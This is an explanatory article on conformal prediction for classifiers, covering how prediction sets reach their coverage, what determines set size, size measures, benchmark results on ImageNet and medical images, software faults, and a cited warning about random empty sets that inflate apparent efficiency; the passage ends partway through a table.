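# Prediction-Set Size and Coverage in Safety-Relevant Classifiers, and How to Report Both

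## How a prediction set gets its coverage, and what decides its size

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might match a photograph to the object it shows, a tissue sample to a diagnosis, or a message to "harmful" or "harmless". Most classifiers compute a number between 0 and 1 for every label, with the numbers adding up to 1, and report the label with the highest number. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that nothing in how a neural network produces these numbers guarantees that they are accurate probabilities. A label scored 0.95 may be right far less than 95% of the time.

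Conformal prediction is a family of methods that deals with this by replacing the single label with a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one in a share of cases that the user fixes beforehand. That share is the coverage of the sets. The user picks α, the tolerated share of misses, and the target coverage is 1 − α. With α = 0.1, for example, the sets should contain the true label 90% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, credits Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik with describing an early form in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues with introducing split conformal prediction in 2002. Most people use the split version because it works with an already trained classifier and needs only some additional labelled cases.

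Coverage and size have to be read together. A list of every diagnosis in the catalogue always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help a doctor choose among them. A list of three candidates is useful if the doctor knows how often such lists omit the correct diagnosis.

### From probabilities to a set

The method starts from a trained classifier and n labelled cases that played no part in its training, the calibration set.

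1. For each calibration case, compute a score for the true label, a number that is high when the label fits the input badly according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label, and put into the set each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

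With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the third step gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Suppose that score is 0.83. A label then enters the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.17. If there are four possible labels, an input with probabilities 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 gets a set with one label, a singleton. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 produce a set of two. Probabilities of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20 produce the full set, which contains all four labels.

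The cut-off is as low as 0.17 because the model assigned the true label a probability of 0.17 in one of the 19 calibration cases and even less in another.

### Why the true label is usually in the set

The new case has a true-label score even if nobody knows its label yet, so together with the 19 calibration cases there are 20 such scores. Suppose the 20 cases are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, with a probability of 1/20 for each. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

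For any n and α, the same count gives a coverage of ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) if no two scores are equal. This coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1), and ties can only increase it.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula takes the 19th smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th smallest score, because 90% of 20 is 18, would give coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%.

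The coverage argument uses exchangeability only once, to claim that every rank is equally likely. Exchangeability holds when the cases are independent draws from one distribution, or a random sample without replacement from a finite pool, such as one hospital's archive. If the hospital calibrates on last year's patients and a different kind of patient starts to arrive, the new scores may be systematically higher than the old ones, in which case the 90% coverage guarantee no longer applies.

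The coverage argument does not assume that the classifier is good. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that, once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on whether the predictor is correct. Coverage can therefore hold even if the classifier is old or was trained on data from a different source.

The user does have to keep the calibration set separate from the data used to train or choose the classifier, though. A classifier trained on the calibration cases would tend to fit them unusually well, so their scores, and therefore the threshold, would be too low. Even using the set only to choose between finished models can break the guarantee. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone picks whichever of two models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then calibrates on that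 same set. Coverage of 1 − α is no longer guaranteed, because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on those cases.

### Coverage of what

Marginal coverage is the share of all cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. Class-conditional coverage is the same share computed only over cases whose true label is a given class. Size-stratified coverage is the share computed only over cases whose sets have a given size, such as singletons.

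The recipe above guarantees only marginal coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so coverage with any one calibration set can be somewhat above or below the target.

Marginal coverage and set size can both look excellent even when a classifier fails on an entire class. Suppose 95% of messages are harmless and 5% are harmful, and a filter gives every message a prediction set containing only the label "harmless". Marginal coverage is 95% and every set is a singleton, but class-conditional coverage for harmful messages is zero.

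To fix this, the user sorts the calibration cases by true class and computes a separate threshold for each class. A candidate label for a new input must then pass the threshold for its class. The rank argument applies within each class, so each class reaches the target coverage. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, values this because it gives control over the set-valued counterparts of false positives and false negatives, which are rarely equally serious.

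Size-stratified coverage matters because users are likely to trust small sets most. Suppose that 60% of the sets are singletons and contain the truth 85% of the time, while the larger sets contain it 97.5% of the time. Marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but the singletons, which look most definite, miss the truth 15% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends checking for this by grouping the test cases by set size, computing the coverage in each group, and looking at the lowest figure.

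### Why no method covers each individual

A patient wants to know whether the set is reliable for someone with exactly their symptoms, but marginal coverage only guarantees reliability on average over all patients, and a set can be unreliable for some groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements have a 95% chance of being right on average over all patients but no chance of being right for patients under 25. Hullman and colleagues nonetheless found applied papers that present conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

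A method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage for every individual input only by returning nearly useless sets. Vovk proved this for classification, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method achieves 90% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution of the data, and suppose inputs vary continuously, so that any exact input has zero probability. Take any input x and any label y, however absurd the pairing. Now suppose a second distribution is identical to the real one except that, with some tiny probability ε, it produces exactly x with the label y. Under that distribution x always has the label y, so the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time.

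But n calibration cases from the second world contain the odd event with a probability of at most nε. Otherwise they look just like cases from the real world, and the method has to treat them the same way. So in the real world, too, it includes y in the set for x with a probability of at least 90% minus nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability must be at least 90%. The same argument applies to every label, so with K labels the expected size of the set for x is at least 0.9K.

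A method that uses no data could do as well by returning the full set 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The theorem is strong because it applies to every continuous distribution of inputs, including the easy ones, so a method with this property cannot reserve large sets for hard problems.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would avoid the difficulty. They studied numerical outcomes, where a prediction set is usually an interval, and required 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% marginal coverage, because even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for every distribution does essentially better. The same method of separate thresholds can provide coverage for groups that the user names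 in advance and that appear often enough in the calibration set. Later work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), starts from this limit and studies other targets between marginal and individual coverage.

### A useless model can reach the target

When scores do not tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that this bound does not translate directly into a bound on set size. The sets must be large enough to make up for the model's errors, so a bad model can produce large sets even when coverage is close to the target.

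Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, imagine a company that sells quality-control software to manufacturers. Its customers ask first how often the software will err and then how big its prediction sets will be. In the extreme case, software that always returned every label would have an error rate of zero, but customers would not want it.

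A model can also be worthless and meet the target without always returning the full set. Angelopoulos and Bates mention the case of scores that are pure random noise, where each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage. The size follows from the rank argument. Let the score of every label, right or wrong, be an independent draw from one continuous distribution. Take a new input and any one of its K labels. Its score and the n calibration scores are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so each rank is equally likely, and the label enters the set with probability k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the rank of the threshold. That probability is about 1 − α for the true label and for every false one. The average size is the sum of these chances over the K labels:

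average size = K × k/(n+1) ≈ (1 − α)K.

With 10 labels, 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the set size is 9 labels out of 10. By Vovk's theorem, this is also the minimum for any method that guarantees coverage for each individual.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the scores must be continuous. If a model gave every label the same score, all labels would tie at the threshold and every set would be full. Second, all labels must have the same score distribution. This second condition is unnecessary if the classes are equally common and the scores are independent of the true label. Coverage is then the average of the K labels' chances of entering the set, and size is their sum, so size equals K times coverage. The condition is needed when some classes are more common than others. For example, the message filter ignores its input and still gets 95% coverage from one label, because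 one class is so common.

With only two labels, a useless model can produce sets that look informative. At 90% coverage and with a large calibration set, about 81% of its sets contain both labels, 18% contain one and 1% are empty. The single-label sets are right only half the time, but marginal coverage is still 90% (81% plus half of 18%). Size-stratified coverage reveals the problem because it measures coverage separately for each set size.

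Real models reach the same coverage with far smaller sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) prepared three classification tasks for an experiment with human participants: naming everyday objects photographed from awkward angles (ObjectNet), identifying the emotion in Reddit comments (GoEmotions), and identifying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (Few-NERD). They balanced the classes in each task, so an uninformative model would need a set size of K times the coverage.

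| Task | Labels | Model's first choice correct | Coverage | Average size | Average size, uninformative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 18.8 |
| GoEmotions | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 9.2 |
| Few-NERD | 10 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 9.8 |

A report that gave only the coverage column could describe either kind of model.

### What makes the sets larger or smaller

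Dhillon and colleagues derived a formula for the average size when the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution. For classification with continuous scores it reads

average size = ∫ P(Bin(n, F(r)) ≤ k − 1) · m(r) dr.

Here F(r) is the probability that a calibration score falls below r, and m(r) is the density of scores at r for a new input, summed over all K labels. Bin(n, F(r)) is the number of calibration scores below r. The threshold is at least r when no more than k − 1 calibration scores lie below r, so the first factor is the probability that a label with score r is included in the set. For the useless model, m is K times the density of the calibration scores, and the integral equals K × k/(n+1), as before. The model, the data and the choice of score affect the expected set size through F and m, while α and n affect it through the binomial term.

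The model's accuracy affects set size most directly. An accurate model gives true labels low scores, which lowers the threshold, and gives false labels high scores, which keeps them out of the set. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was correct in 67% of cases, so reaching 90% coverage required adding more labels. *C-Adapter* (2024), a paper on adapting classifiers to produce smaller sets, gives a lower bound on average set size that falls as top-k accuracy rises. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the true label is among the model's k most probable labels.

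Even a perfect model would produce some sets with more than one label, because some inputs are ambiguous. If a photograph of a skin lesion is equally likely to show melanoma or psoriasis, a set containing only one of them will be wrong for half of such photographs. A large set can therefore reflect a weak model or an ambiguous input, and the user cannot tell which from the size alone.

The user chooses the score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in the procedure. Among the common options, LAC scores a label by its own probability, APS by the cumulative probability from the most likely label down to that one, and RAPS by the cumulative probability with a penalty on large sets. All three reach the marginal coverage target with the same classifier, but they distribute labels differently between easy and hard inputs.

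A smaller α raises the threshold, which can enlarge the sets but never shrink them. In the table, the Few-NERD model was more accurate than the ObjectNet model and had half as many labels, yet its sets were slightly larger on average, probably because its coverage target was much stricter (97.9% against 93.5%). To include the last few per cent of true labels, the threshold has to rise to the scores of the model's worst mistakes, and a threshold that high also admits many false labels.

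The size of the calibration set matters mainly when the set is small, because of the rounding in the formula. With 18 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the largest, and coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%. Adding one more case lowers coverage to exactly 90% and makes the prediction sets smaller on average.

The recipe can return only full sets when n is below 1/α − 1, because the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration score and that rank is then greater than n. For α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than 9 calibration cases. With 8 cases, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which doesn't exist, so by convention it is set to infinity and every label is included. Setting it at the highest of the 8 scores instead would give only 8/9, or 88.9%, coverage, short of the 90% target, because the new case has a 1 in 9 chance of scoring worse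 than all 8 calibration cases.

By the same arithmetic, a 99% target needs at least 99 calibration cases. When the user sets a separate threshold for each class, each class needs that many. A class with fewer than 99 enters every prediction set, and this will often be the rare and dangerous class that the user most wanted to rule out.

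## ImageNet: measuring how large the sets are

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its standard test, a classifier picks one of 1,000 labels for each image. A model with random scores would need about 900 labels per set to reach 90% coverage. ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, needs far fewer. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, reports that its first choice is correct for 76.15% of ImageNet images, so it can reach 90% coverage only by returning more than one label for some images.

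Researchers call the size of the sets their inefficiency. They measure it in several ways, which can disagree about which method is better.

### Size measures on five small sets

Some measures count the labels in each set. Others use p-values, which compare the score of a candidate label with the n calibration scores:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of y) / (n + 1).

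A high score therefore gives a low p-value. Under the threshold rule from the previous section, a label enters the set exactly when its p-value is above α, so the p-values determine the sets for every α.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats, dogs, foxes and wolves, with 19 calibration images and α = 0.1. All p-values are then multiples of 0.05, and the prediction set contains every label whose p-value is at least 0.15. Here are five invented images.

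| Image | True label | p(cat) | p(dog) | p(fox) | p(wolf) | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | dog | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | dog, wolf |
| 3 | wolf | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | dog, fox, wolf |
| 4 | fox | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | (empty) |
| 5 | fox | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cat |

Coverage is only 60%, because the example includes an empty set and a one-label set with the wrong label. In the formulas below, T is the number of test images, C is the prediction set for an image, and #C is the number of labels in that set. The outer sums run over the images.

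| Measure | Formula | Five images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | (1/T) Σ #C | (1 + 2 + 3 + 0 + 1)/5 | 1.4 |
| Share of singletons | (images with #C = 1)/T | 2/5 | 40% |
| Share of empty sets | (images with #C = 0)/T | 1/5 | 20% |
| Share of sets with several labels | (images with #C > 1)/T | 2/5 | 40% |
| Excess | (1/T) Σ max(#C − 1, 0) | (0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0)/5 | 0.6 |
| Observed excess | (1/T) Σ (false labels in C) | (0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1)/5 | 0.8 |
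| Sum of p-values | (1/T) Σ (sum of all p-values) | (1.05 + 1.10 + 1.15 + 0.25 + 0.60)/5 | 0.83 |
| Fuzziness | (1/T) Σ (sum of all p-values − largest p-value) | (0.15 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.20)/5 | 0.32 |
| Observed fuzziness | (1/T) Σ (sum of p-values of false labels) | (0.15 + 0.50 + 0.85 + 0.15 + 0.50)/5 | 0.43 |

Images 1 and 5 both have the set "cat", which is right for image 1 and wrong for image 5. Both images add the same amount to average size and excess, but only image 5 adds to observed excess, because the label in its set is false. Only the "observed" measures need the true labels of the test images.

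Average size always equals observed excess plus coverage, here 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, because each set consists of its false labels plus the true label if the set contains it. Two methods with the same coverage therefore rank the same way by average size as by observed excess. The empty set for image 4 lowers the average size even though it is a miss, so average size can be manipulated.

### Measures that reward true probabilities

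In *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) asked which score would do best on each of ten size measures if a developer knew the true probability of every label for every image. They call a measure probabilistic if the true probabilities are always an optimal score for it. Four of the measures are probabilistic: average size, observed excess, the sum of p-values and observed fuzziness. The other six, including excess, plain fuzziness and the share of sets with several labels, are not probabilistic when there are more than two labels.

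The idea resembles a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe. Vovk and colleagues avoid the word "proper" for size measures because they think some of the other measures might still be useful. But Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, uses the term "conditionally proper" and proves that the property also holds for the average of −ln p over the false labels.

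Average size qualifies because, for a given coverage, it is smallest when the sets include every label whose true probability is above a single cut-off. Adding a label to one image's set increases that set's size by one and increases coverage by the probability that the label is the true one. To reach 90% coverage with the smallest average size, we therefore add the most probable labels first, across all images, and stop when coverage reaches 90%.

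An example from Vovk and colleagues shows how the share of sets with several labels can mislead. Every image looks the same, and its three possible labels have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target coverage is 80%. A cut-off on the true probabilities always returns the two most likely labels, which gives 80% coverage and an average size of 2. Another rule treats the two less likely labels as interchangeable. It returns all three labels 60% of the time and only the most likely one 40% of the time. Its coverage is also 80% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), but its average size is 2.2. Only 60% of its sets contain several labels, compared with 100% under the cut-off, so a developer who wants as many single-label sets as possible would choose it, even though it ignores the difference between a 30% label and a 20% label. On ImageNet, the same kind of rule would ignore differences among 999 labels.

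*From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2018) proves that the same four measures qualify when each class has its own threshold. Both proofs assume that the developer knows the true probabilities. A real network only estimates them, so using its estimates as the score may not produce the smallest sets.

### LAC, APS and RAPS

Let q(y) be the model's probability for label y, and r(y) its rank, with 1 for the most probable label. The three common scores are:

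- LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifiers): s(y) = 1 − q(y)
- APS (adaptive prediction sets): s(y) = (sum of q over all labels ranked above y) + U × q(y)
- RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets): s(y) = APS score + λ × max(0, r(y) − k_reg)

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the label's own probability counts. In RAPS, the user chooses the penalty size λ and the rank k_reg after which the penalty starts. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) calls LAC the probability score because it applies the same probability cut-off to every input.

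The scores differ most on hard images. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the model gives each of 50 dog breeds a probability of 2%. LAC with a cut-off of 17%, as in the previous section's example, returns an empty set. APS with U = 1 and a threshold of 0.9 returns 45 breeds. RAPS with λ = 0.2, k_reg = 1, U = 1 and a threshold of 1.1 returns five, because each breed after the first adds a penalty of 0.2 to the score, compared with 0.02 from its probability.

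LAC keeps the average set small but has lower coverage on hard images. APS gives hard images more labels, but the model's many tiny probabilities are noisy, and adding them up can make the sets very large. RAPS removes this long tail. If λ is too large, though, a label's rank almost entirely determines whether it is included. Every image then gets about the same number of labels, and set size no longer indicates how hard the image was.

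Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet with nine classifiers whose accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. For each of 100 random splits they used 20,000 images for calibration and tuning and another 20,000 for testing. All methods came close to the 90% target overall. LAC had the smallest sets on average and APS the largest. Jang and Lee then sorted the test images into 50 equal groups by difficulty and looked for the group whose coverage was furthest from 90%. Averaged over the nine classifiers, this worst gap was 30.4 percentage points for LAC, 15.5 for RAPS and 6.5 for APS.

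Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a gap of 30 points from the 90% target must be a shortfall, meaning that only about 60% of the sets in the worst group contained the true label. For one of the classifiers, ViT-L-16, the figure with LAC was about 44%. With 400 images per group, chance alone would make the worst of 50 groups miss the target by three or four points, so the result for APS is not much worse than what perfectly even coverage would produce.

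### Why one α can mislead

Boman plots the average size of ResNet-50's prediction sets on ImageNet against α, the share of misses the user tolerates. Near α = 0 the sets contain almost all 1,000 labels, and they shrink as α increases. The plot marks α = 0.24, the error rate of the model's first choice, and α = 0.12, half of that. Above 0.24, where the user tolerates more misses than the first choice alone would produce, empty sets become common.

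The same α can therefore be much harder to meet on one dataset than on another. On ImageNet, α = 0.1 is demanding for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels, the network's accuracy is 96.93%. Always returning only the network's top label would already exceed the 90% coverage target, so a method can bring coverage down to 90% only by leaving some sets empty. Average size at α = 0.1 is then a poor measure of how well a score handles hard images.

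Boman proposes measuring size at α = (1 − accuracy)/2 instead, so that every method has to halve the error rate of the model's first choice. For ResNet-50, α is then 0.119 on ImageNet and 0.015 on CIFAR-10. Boman presents this as only a partial remedy, since set size still depends on the model.

The benchmark itself uses an average over many values of α, from 0.001 up to the model's error rate. Boman calibrated on 40,000 ImageNet images, tested on 10,000 and repeated this for 100 random splits. Each of the two CIFAR datasets provided 10,000 images for calibration and 10,000 for testing. These are the median results for ResNet-50.

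| Score | ImageNet (1,000 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 15.5 | 6.71 | 1.19 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| Label distance | 8.46 | 5.57 | 1.14 |
| Mean distance | 8.53 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 4.25 | 1.12 |

Label distance compares the model's probabilities with a prediction that puts all the probability on the label. Mean distance compares the model's output with its average output for calibration images with that label. Fast gradient estimates how far the network's internal features would have to move for the network to put all the probability on the label. These ResNet-50 results do not include plain LAC.

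No score gives the smallest sets on every dataset. RAPS gives far fewer labels than APS on ImageNet but more on CIFAR-10. Boman used the same λ = 0.2 throughout, so some of these differences may reflect poor tuning. Set size can also depend heavily on how distance is measured. With label distance on ImageNet, using the angle between the two probability vectors gives 8.46 labels, while using the straight-line distance gives 137.7.

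The averages are not comparable across models. ViT-B16, which has an accuracy of 81.07% on ImageNet, averages 25.8 labels with APS, while the less accurate ResNet-50 averages 15.5. But ViT-B16's average covers only values of α up to 0.19, while ResNet-50's extends to 0.24, so the more accurate model is averaged over stricter coverage targets.

Boman also suggests the area under the whole curve, from α = 0 to α = 1. This area equals the sum of p-values, which Vovk and colleagues had already studied, although Boman knows of no earlier attempt to combine α and size in one number. A label with a p-value of 0.35 belongs to the set for every α below 0.35, so it contributes 0.35 to the area. For the five animal pictures, the area is 0.83. The area is a probabilistic measure, but it gives α = 0.8, which hardly anyone would use, as much weight as α = 0.05.

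The choice of α can even reverse a ranking. Zhang and Bates show that when a model receives extra information, the drop in average set size approximates a measure of information gain that depends on α. In one synthetic example, they compare two features that are almost equally informative by Shannon mutual information, the standard measure. One feature shrinks the sets more at coverage levels above 60%, and the other does at lower levels. A report would show this reversal only if it gave set sizes at several coverage targets.

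### Making the sets smaller

A developer can shrink the sets by changing the score or by improving the classifier's predictions. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) tests a new calibration method on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and reports a large reduction in set size that came entirely from changing the score. With a simple score based on the highest probability and an 80% coverage target, the new method's sets averaged 125.3 labels, while those from ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 122.7 with slightly lower coverage. When the new method used a score based on all the model's probabilities, its sets averaged 40.3 labels at 80.0% coverage.

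*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025), by Divya Shanmugam and colleagues, shrinks prediction sets by improving the classifier's predictions. The method crops, flips or zooms each image, runs the classifier on every version and combines the results. It learns how to combine them from some of the labelled images otherwise used for calibration. According to MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025), the sets became 10% to 30% smaller on standard image benchmarks, with the same coverage guarantee and no retraining. The gain in accuracy more than made up for the smaller calibration set.

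### Larger sets because of software defaults

Software can also change set size without the user noticing. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited the latest versions of thirteen software packages in November 2026 and found about thirty faults. The main libraries' basic split-conformal routines met their targets in every test, and most of the faults were in optional settings and newer features.

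MAPIE, the most widely used Python package for conformal prediction, leaves out the random number U by default when it runs APS and RAPS, which makes the sets valid but larger than they need to be. In tests with 10 classes and a 90% target, APS covered 97.5% and RAPS 96.9%, with sets about 20% larger than the randomised versions. In one comparison, MAPIE's default APS averaged 2.05 labels per set, while the randomised APS in Manokhin's own package averaged 1.73 at 89.9% coverage.

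Leaving out U does not necessarily raise coverage. Boman explains that the coverage argument works for any fixed value of U, apart from ties, if the software uses the same score for calibration and prediction. In Boman's ImageNet tests, replacing the random U with 0.001 reduced APS's average set size from 20.9 labels to 15.5. Coverage rises above the target if the software keeps adding labels until their total probability passes the threshold, because the last label added then has a score above the threshold. This probably causes MAPIE's extra coverage.

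Other faults made sets too small. PUNCC, another Python package, never returned more labels than there were images in the batch. When a user submitted one image at a time, APS and RAPS covered 45% instead of 90%. These results come from synthetic data, and Manokhin wrote a competing package, but others can reproduce the faults with the published scripts.

Boman argues that papers don't need to report coverage as an evaluation result, because only chance or a faulty implementation can make it differ from the target. The audit shows that faulty implementations are common enough to make coverage worth reporting. A reader who saw only the set sizes would conclude that PUNCC's sets were more informative.

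### A good average that hides failures

Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, give a medical example of what an average can hide. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on OrganAMNIST, which contains 58,850 small CT images of 11 kinds of organ and bone. The model's top prediction was correct for 93.20% of the 17,778 test images. They applied RAPS with a 90% coverage target and chose the λ that minimized the average set size.

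The penalty had in effect turned the set-valued classifier back into an ordinary one. Coverage was 93.21% and the average set size was 1.00, which looks close to perfect, but only 10 of the 17,778 sets contained more than one label. The first choice was already more accurate than the target required, so the method could meet the target without adding labels to indicate uncertainty.

Octadion and colleagues emphasise that only 60% of those larger sets contained the true label, but there were only 10 such sets, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The singletons are stronger evidence of a problem. Their coverage was 93.23%, high enough to pass a check of coverage by set size, yet they accounted for about 1,200 of the roughly 1,207 misses. The misses were also concentrated in certain organs. When the network's first choice was "left kidney", it was right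 only 71.2% of the time, because it often confused that organ with the right kidney or the spleen. Nearly every set contained just the first choice, so a doctor who saw the single label "left kidney" would have been misled in more than a quarter of cases.

As a remedy, Octadion and colleagues group the sets by size, compute the coverage in each group, and choose the λ that minimizes the largest deviation from 90%. With this rule, 1,244 sets contained several labels, and coverage was at least 94% in every size group. The average size rose only to 1.09. The pattern was similar on PathMNIST, a collection of colon tissue images, although coverage in the worst group was 88%.

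When Octadion and colleagues repeated the procedure with other size groups and other candidate values, it always chose λ = 0, which removes the penalty and turns RAPS into APS. Some of the other results are hard to explain. LAC covered only 80.5% of the OrganAMNIST test images at a 90% target, which should not happen with a large calibration set and exchangeable data. Perhaps the test images were harder than the calibration images, in which case the coverage guarantee would not apply to any of the methods compared.

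### Checking coverage on hard images

The usual summary of size-stratified coverage is the largest deviation in any size group:

worst gap = max over size groups g of |coverage in g − (1 − α)|.

Jang and Lee point out that this number is unreliable when the groups are very unequal in size. Coverage in a tiny group is mostly noise, and coverage in a group with nearly all the images will be close to the target almost automatically. The OrganAMNIST sets had both problems, with 10 images in one group and 17,768 in the other.

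Jang and Lee therefore group images by difficulty instead of set size. They add slight random noise to each image several times and measure how similar the model's outputs remain. An image is easy if the output hardly changes. They sort the images by this measure, divide them into equal-sized groups, and report the worst coverage gap, as in their comparison of LAC, APS and RAPS. They also report how closely average set size tracks difficulty across the groups, here using the rank of the true label to measure difficulty.

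To test the second number, they checked how often harder groups of images received larger sets, and compared five measures by how well each predicted this. Their measure ranked first in 24 of 36 combinations of model and score, and second in the other 12. It works less well for very accurate models, because when the true label ranks first for nearly every image, there is little difference in difficulty to track.

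They also calibrated a separate threshold for each difficulty group. With the LAC score, this reduced the average worst gap from 30.4 points to 5.0. The sets were larger than those of plain LAC but similar in size to those of the other methods.

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* avoids fixed groups altogether. It trains a second classifier to predict, from the input, whether the prediction set contains the true label. If coverage were 90% for every input, no classifier could do better than answering "90%" each time. The quantity it reports, the excess risk of the target coverage, is the amount by which the second classifier beats that constant answer:

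excess risk = average loss of the constant answer 1 − α − average loss of the second classifier.

With a suitable loss, this estimates the average distance between an input's coverage and the target. In the previous section's example, 60% of the sets were singletons, with 85% coverage, and the rest had 97.5% coverage. If coverage depended only on set size, the average distance from the 90% target would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6 percentage points.

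The second classifier must be tested on images it was not trained on, or it could appear to find patterns that are only noise. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can be too low but never too high. A clear positive value therefore shows that coverage is uneven, while a value near zero may only mean that the second classifier was too weak to detect the unevenness.

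## Random empty sets: a better average size with worse predictions

An empty set always misses the true label, but it adds nothing to the average size. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* to make almost any conformal method look better. They call this the Prejudicial Trick and offer it as a warning, not for deployment.

Suppose two doctors estimate how long patients will take to recover. Past records show that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years" and is right 60% of the time. Bob says "zero to five years" with a probability of 75%, and otherwise says "zero years", an interval of zero length. He is right for 0.75 × 80% = 60% of patients, the same as Alice, but his intervals average only 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, against 4 for hers. Bob therefore matches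 Alice on coverage and beats her on average length, but he tells a randomly chosen quarter of his patients that they will recover at once, and a patient who asks twice may get two different answers.

### The algorithm

The trick can be added to any conformal method. The user chooses a target coverage of 1 − α and a probability p between 1 − α and 1. For each new input, the algorithm does the following:

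1. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. On tails, return an empty set. If the outcome is a number, return an interval that contains only the model's point prediction.
3. On heads, return the set that the ordinary method would give at the stricter miss rate α′ = 1 − (1 − α)/p.

The proof that coverage survives takes one line. An empty set never contains the true label, and a set from step 3 contains it with a probability of at least 1 − α′, which equals (1 − α)/p. The coin is independent of the input and its label, so

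coverage ≥ (1 − p) × 0 + p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α.

Suppose α = 0.1 and p = 0.96, so that α′ = 1 − 0.9/0.96 = 0.0625. Out of 1,000 inputs, about 40 get an empty set. The other 960 get sets with 93.75% coverage, so 900 of those contain the true label, the same number as with the ordinary method.

A classifier that sometimes declines to answer should decline on hard inputs, but this trick chooses the 40 empty sets at random. That is a flaw even if the empty sets are visible failures and the remaining sets are more reliable than before. With numerical outcomes, the failures aren't even visible, because an interval of zero length looks like a very precise answer.

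### When the average size falls

Let S(α) be the average size of the ordinary sets at miss rate α. The trick's sets have an average size of (1 − p) × 0 + p × S(α′), so the trick looks better whenever

p × S(α′) < S(α).

With p = 0.96, the stricter sets can be up to 4.2% larger than the ordinary ones before the advantage disappears. Here are two invented classifiers, each with ten labels.

| | Average size at α = 0.1 | Average size at α′ = 0.0625 | Average size with the trick |
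|---|---|---|---|
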